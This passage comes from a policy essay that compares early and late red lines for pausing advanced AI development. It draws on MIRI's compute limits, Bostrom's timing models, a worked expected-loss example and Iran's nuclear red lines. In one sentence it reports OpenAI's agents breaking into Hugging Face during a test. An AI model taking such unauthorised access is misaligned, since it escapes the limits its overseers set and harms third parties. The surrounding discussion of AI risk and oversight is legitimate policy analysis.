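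A bigger difficulty is that the danger is usually less visible when less money is at stake, so an early line may be cheap to obey but hard to back with a believable threat.

The second argument for an early line is that outsiders can see chips and data centres more easily than they can see what a model can do. This is the basis of MIRI's proposal. MIRI calls a response to working automated researchers "as late in the game as one could possibly react", and first considers moving the line back to the abilities that would make such researchers possible. It finds three problems:

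- Abilities advance together, so a model built to be good at programming will probably also be better at AI research.
- Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task.
- They can make a model much more capable after training, with better tools and further adjustment.

A foreign government would face all three problems while watching from a distance. MIRI therefore places the line earlier still, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. The aim would be to prevent advanced AI development altogether instead of managing its last stages.

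A limit on manufacturing would reduce the number of chips in the world, while a limit on concentration would let people own chips but not gather too many in one place. Under a concentration limit, a state that abandoned the agreement could assemble a large data centre fairly quickly from chips it already had.

Either version would become harder to maintain as algorithms improved. Suppose the computation needed for a dangerous model falls by a factor of three each year. A limit that is just strict enough today would have to be nine times stricter in two years and about 80 times stricter in four. It would then cover many more ordinary users, and inspectors would have to find much smaller sites. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that if hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI could advance explosively when the pause ends. Limiting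 chip manufacturing would reduce the stock of unused hardware, but researchers could still find better algorithms.

Enforcement could also be very dangerous. MIRI recalls a 2023 article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that countries agree to a moratorium and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. A data centre is easy to find, but bombing one in a nuclear-armed state could start a war, and the government that did it might have no dangerous model to show as justification. MIRI leaves open what would lead the United States or China to go beyond export controls. Until that is answered, states could monitor the proposed line but might not be willing to enforce it.

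The third argument is that an early line gives people time to react. Climate treaties can take a decade or more to negotiate. Nuclear arms talks between two countries may take years to begin and another three or four to produce a treaty. If governments wait for a dangerous model before they start negotiating, they will probably be too late. Waiting may also make enforcement harder, because AI that can do the work of a research team might let a few people make progress in secret. They would still need enough computing power to run it, so a limit on chips would help somewhat.

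Extra time helps only if people can use it well, though. During an early pause, safety researchers must work without the systems that will eventually matter most. Governments can also negotiate a late threshold while development continues, so the need to start talks early is not a reason to pause early.

### The case for a late line

Many people who favour a late line want a conditional pause, which begins only when a model reaches a stated level in agreed tests. For example, a government might require a halt once a model could complete 80 percent of the steps needed to replicate itself, with 80 percent reliability. Development could resume once the developer showed that the danger would not arise.

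Like other if-then commitments, such a rule should attract less opposition than an immediate halt, and it does not require anyone to stop something they are already doing. Supporters also expect people to become more willing to pause as evidence accumulates. A late pause might then last longer than an early one, giving researchers more time in total.

A late line relies on evidence that persuades people in time. Anthropic's biology tests were inconclusive and did not provide it, and the clearest evidence may come only from a disaster. A conditional pause can allow for this by triggering at test results well below the dangerous level, but the lower the trigger, the more the rule resembles an early line.

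A late line should also cause fewer false alarms, because it does not stop every large model to catch the few dangerous ones. But with the same test, a developer can usually reduce false alarms only by accepting more missed crossings. Raising the score that triggers a response from 50 to 80 percent lets through some dangerous models along with the harmless ones. If a missed crossing does far more harm than a false alarm, a low rate of false alarms may mean the line is too high.

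Bostrom provides the most detailed argument about lost benefits. He estimates that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and expects superintelligence to be able to prevent many of these deaths. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live without it and 1,400 with it. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

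(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. But it compares launching now with never launching, and most people who want a pause are asking for a delay.

In Bostrom's first timing model, about 2.5 percent of people die in each year of waiting. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 percent, 80 percent of those people would have survived an immediate launch. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by at least about two percentage points. Delay would lose more lives than it saved if a year of safety research lowered the risk only to 19 percent, but it would clearly be worthwhile if the research halved the risk to 10 percent.

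Bostrom expects the largest reductions in risk to come after a system is ready but before its developers deploy it widely. Researchers could then study the system itself and use it in their work. He assumes very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to pause at this point for months or a few years, and in some it is worth speeding up development to reach this point sooner.

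He also models tests that give uncertain information about a system's safety. The best plan is then a rule for deploying sooner if the tests go well and later if they don't, instead of a fixed date. This supports capability thresholds in general, as long as whoever decides is willing to let a bad result change the decision.

Bostrom counts only people alive today, so someone who also values future generations could accept a much longer delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. He shows that medical advances without superintelligence could lengthen the best delay, but does not estimate how likely they are. He states that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

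His late pause may also be hard to carry out. He notes that the leading developer is probably only a few months ahead, so it could not pause alone for a year without losing its lead. A system can do harm before anyone deploys it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. AI that speeds up safety research would also speed up other AI research, perhaps by more, because gains in capability are easier to measure than gains in safety. The expected burst of safety progress would happen only if developers used the system mainly for safety research.

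### A worked comparison

An invented example helps to show which assumptions matter most. Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000. An early line always costs 50 and stops 90 percent of disasters. A late line costs 200, but only if the danger is real, and stops 20 percent. If p is the chance that the danger is real, the expected losses are:

early line = 50 + (10% × 1,000) × p = 50 + 100p

late line = (200 + 80% × 1,000) × p = 1,000p

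At a 20 percent chance of danger, the early line has an expected loss of 70 and the late line 200. At 2 percent, the figures are 52 and 20. The expected losses are equal at about 5.6 percent, so people who agree about everything else could still choose different lines if they disagree about how likely the danger is.

These numbers are unfavorable to the late line. Having no line would also produce an expected loss of 1,000p, because using the late line adds a loss of 200 and prevents an average of 200 in damage. The late line does better if it is more likely to work.

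| Share of disasters the late line stops | Its expected loss at 20% danger | Its expected loss at 2% danger | Early line is better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 200 | 20 | 5.6 percent |
| 60 percent | 120 | 12 | 10 percent |
| 90 percent | 60 | 6 | 25 percent |

The example ignores the possibility that the late line also triggers false alarms. If it had a 10 percent chance of a false alarm when the danger was not real, its expected loss at a 2 percent chance of real danger would rise from 20 to about 40, still less than the early line's 52.

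How long the early restriction lasts can matter more. If it costs 50 a year for ten years, the total is 500, and the original break-even point rises from 5.6 to about 56 percent. Supporters of a permanent limit on chips therefore need to believe either that the danger is very likely or that the limit costs little each year.

The example also assumes that governments will adopt the early line. If there is only a 50 percent chance that they will, and otherwise there is no line, the expected loss at 20 percent danger is 135, the average of 70 and 200. A late line that everyone accepted and that stopped 60 percent of disasters would have a slightly lower expected loss of 120.

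The example holds p fixed, but in practice people revise it as they learn. Someone who now puts the danger at 2 percent could start with a late line and tighten it if the evidence gets worse, provided the danger doesn't arrive first. Trying an early line could also make a later one harder to use. Bostrom warns that if people decide an early pause was pointless, they may refuse to pause when it would help.

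### Two lines for Iran

Iran's nuclear programme offers a real-world comparison, because President Barack Obama and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew different lines for it. Obama's line was an Iranian nuclear weapon, while Netanyahu's was the capability to make one, which he illustrated in a 2012 speech to the United Nations by drawing a red line across a diagram of a bomb.

Netanyahu (2012), in *PM Netanyahu Speech to the UN General Assembly in New York*, said the relevant question was at what stage Iran could no longer be stopped. He wanted to act before Iran finished making medium-enriched uranium. UN News' *At UN General Debate, Israeli leader calls for 'red line' for action* reports that he expected Iran to finish by the following summer at the latest.

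He had a good argument that Iran's enrichment would be much easier to detect than its work on other parts of a bomb. According to the UN General Assembly's summary of his speech, anyone could follow the enrichment in published reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Good Morning America reported his warning that Iran could assemble the fuse in a secret place no bigger than a classroom.

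Hymans and Gratias explain that the two lines depended on different assumptions about testing. Netanyahu's line made sense if Iran would not need to test a bomb, because enough highly enriched uranium would then be practically a bomb. Obama's made sense if Iran would test a bomb when it was ready to build an arsenal. Hymans and Gratias thought Iran was very unlikely to follow Israel in building an arsenal without a test, so they found Obama's line easier to defend.

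In 2015, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, a much lower limit than Netanyahu's. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran's programme advanced. In *A Redline for Iran?*, Brewer and Miller (2021) estimated that Iran might need only a month to produce enough uranium for a bomb. They observed that earlier presidents had not needed to decide exactly what would trigger military action, because Iran had been many months or years away from producing that much.

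By 2024, Iran had clearly passed Netanyahu's original line, which many analysts had taken to mean enough uranium enriched to 20 percent for one weapon. *Blocking the Breakout* (Noronha, 2024) estimated that Iran had enough for roughly five. The paper was written for JINSA, an American think tank that supports close military ties with Israel. Iran also had uranium enriched to 60 percent, which takes about 95 percent of the work needed to reach the 90 percent used in weapons. Israeli officials had indicated in 2023 that their red line was now 90 percent, a later point on the path to a weapon than the original line.

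Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reports that Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60 percent for as many as ten weapons, but the head of the IAEA stressed that this did not mean it had one. The attack therefore came long after Iran had crossed Netanyahu's 2012 line, but without public proof that it had crossed Obama's. American officials said the strikes had set the programme back about two years, while a leaked American intelligence report estimated a few months. The United States and Israel began a second war with Iran on 28 February 2026.

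The bombing also made enrichment much harder to monitor. Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In November 2026, they still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and the US government was offering a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the IAEA referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September for failing to meet its obligations.

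Iran accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. Whether or not that is true, a state that expects an inspector's findings to lead to an attack has a reason to keep inspectors out. An AI threshold that depends on inspecting data centres would have the same weakness if the response to crossing it were to bomb those data centres.

At the end of 2026, the United States still drew its line at an Iranian nuclear weapon. Business Standard's *US no longer seeking agreement with Iran, wants end to war* quotes President Trump as saying, "You cannot let Iran have a nuclear weapon." There was no public evidence that Iran had built one, so the late line may have worked for more than a decade. But sanctions, the 2015 agreement and sabotage may also explain Iran's restraint, and inspectors can no longer confirm that restraint. Noronha argues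 that Iran benefited from staying just short of a weapon, because other countries feared provoking it and offered it relief from sanctions.

An attack in 2012 would have hit a less advanced programme, but it might have started a war over a bomb that Iran would never have built. The 2015 limit seems a better way to use an early line. It was easier for Iran to obey because Iran received relief from sanctions in return, and inspectors could check compliance. Its main weakness was that it depended on the United States continuing to honour the deal.

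### Light duties early, firm ones late

A government could act at several points. It could require companies to register large data centres, then to let outsiders test models above a certain size, then to strengthen security as models get closer to dangerous abilities, and finally to halt if a model crosses the last line. The early duties would cost little and make the halt easier to enforce, because inspectors would already know where the data centres were and how to test the models.

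In the worked example, suppose light early duties always add 5 to the loss and raise the late line's success rate from 20 to 60 percent. If p is the chance of danger, the expected loss becomes 5 + 600p, which is 17 when p is 2 percent and 125 when p is 20 percent. Light early duties combined with the late line do better than either the strict early line or the late line alone when p is between about 1 and 9 percent. Above that, the strict early line is better.

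The advantage disappears if the early duties don't improve the late response. Bostrom warns that poorly designed rules can produce "safety theater", in which companies spend time on compliance without reducing the danger. If the late line still stopped only 20 percent of disasters, the light duties would add 5 to the cost without preventing any more of them.

Layers can also be mistaken for permission because, as Noronha points out, a red line may seem to legitimise everything below it. If a government says it will act when AI research becomes fully automated, a rival may conclude that it can safely automate 90 percent. He recommends imposing consequences for lesser steps too, and avoiding public wording detailed enough for the rival to work out how far it can go. A government can keep more precise lines privately, so that officials notice when they have begun to tolerate something they once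 thought unacceptable.

When progress is fast, a model can pass several layers before anyone has responded to the first. Each layer therefore needs to be far enough from the next to leave time to prepare the safeguards, as an early-warning level does.

The last layer is most likely to fail, because light duties don't reduce what a company loses by halting. A company may comply with every light requirement and then press for changes when it reaches the requirement to halt, much as Anthropic relaxed its most demanding commitments in 2026.

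A short halt that an outside body could extend would be easier to carry out than an indefinite one. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and perhaps let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres were idle. Registering data centres early would help, because inspectors couldn't check one they didn't know existed.
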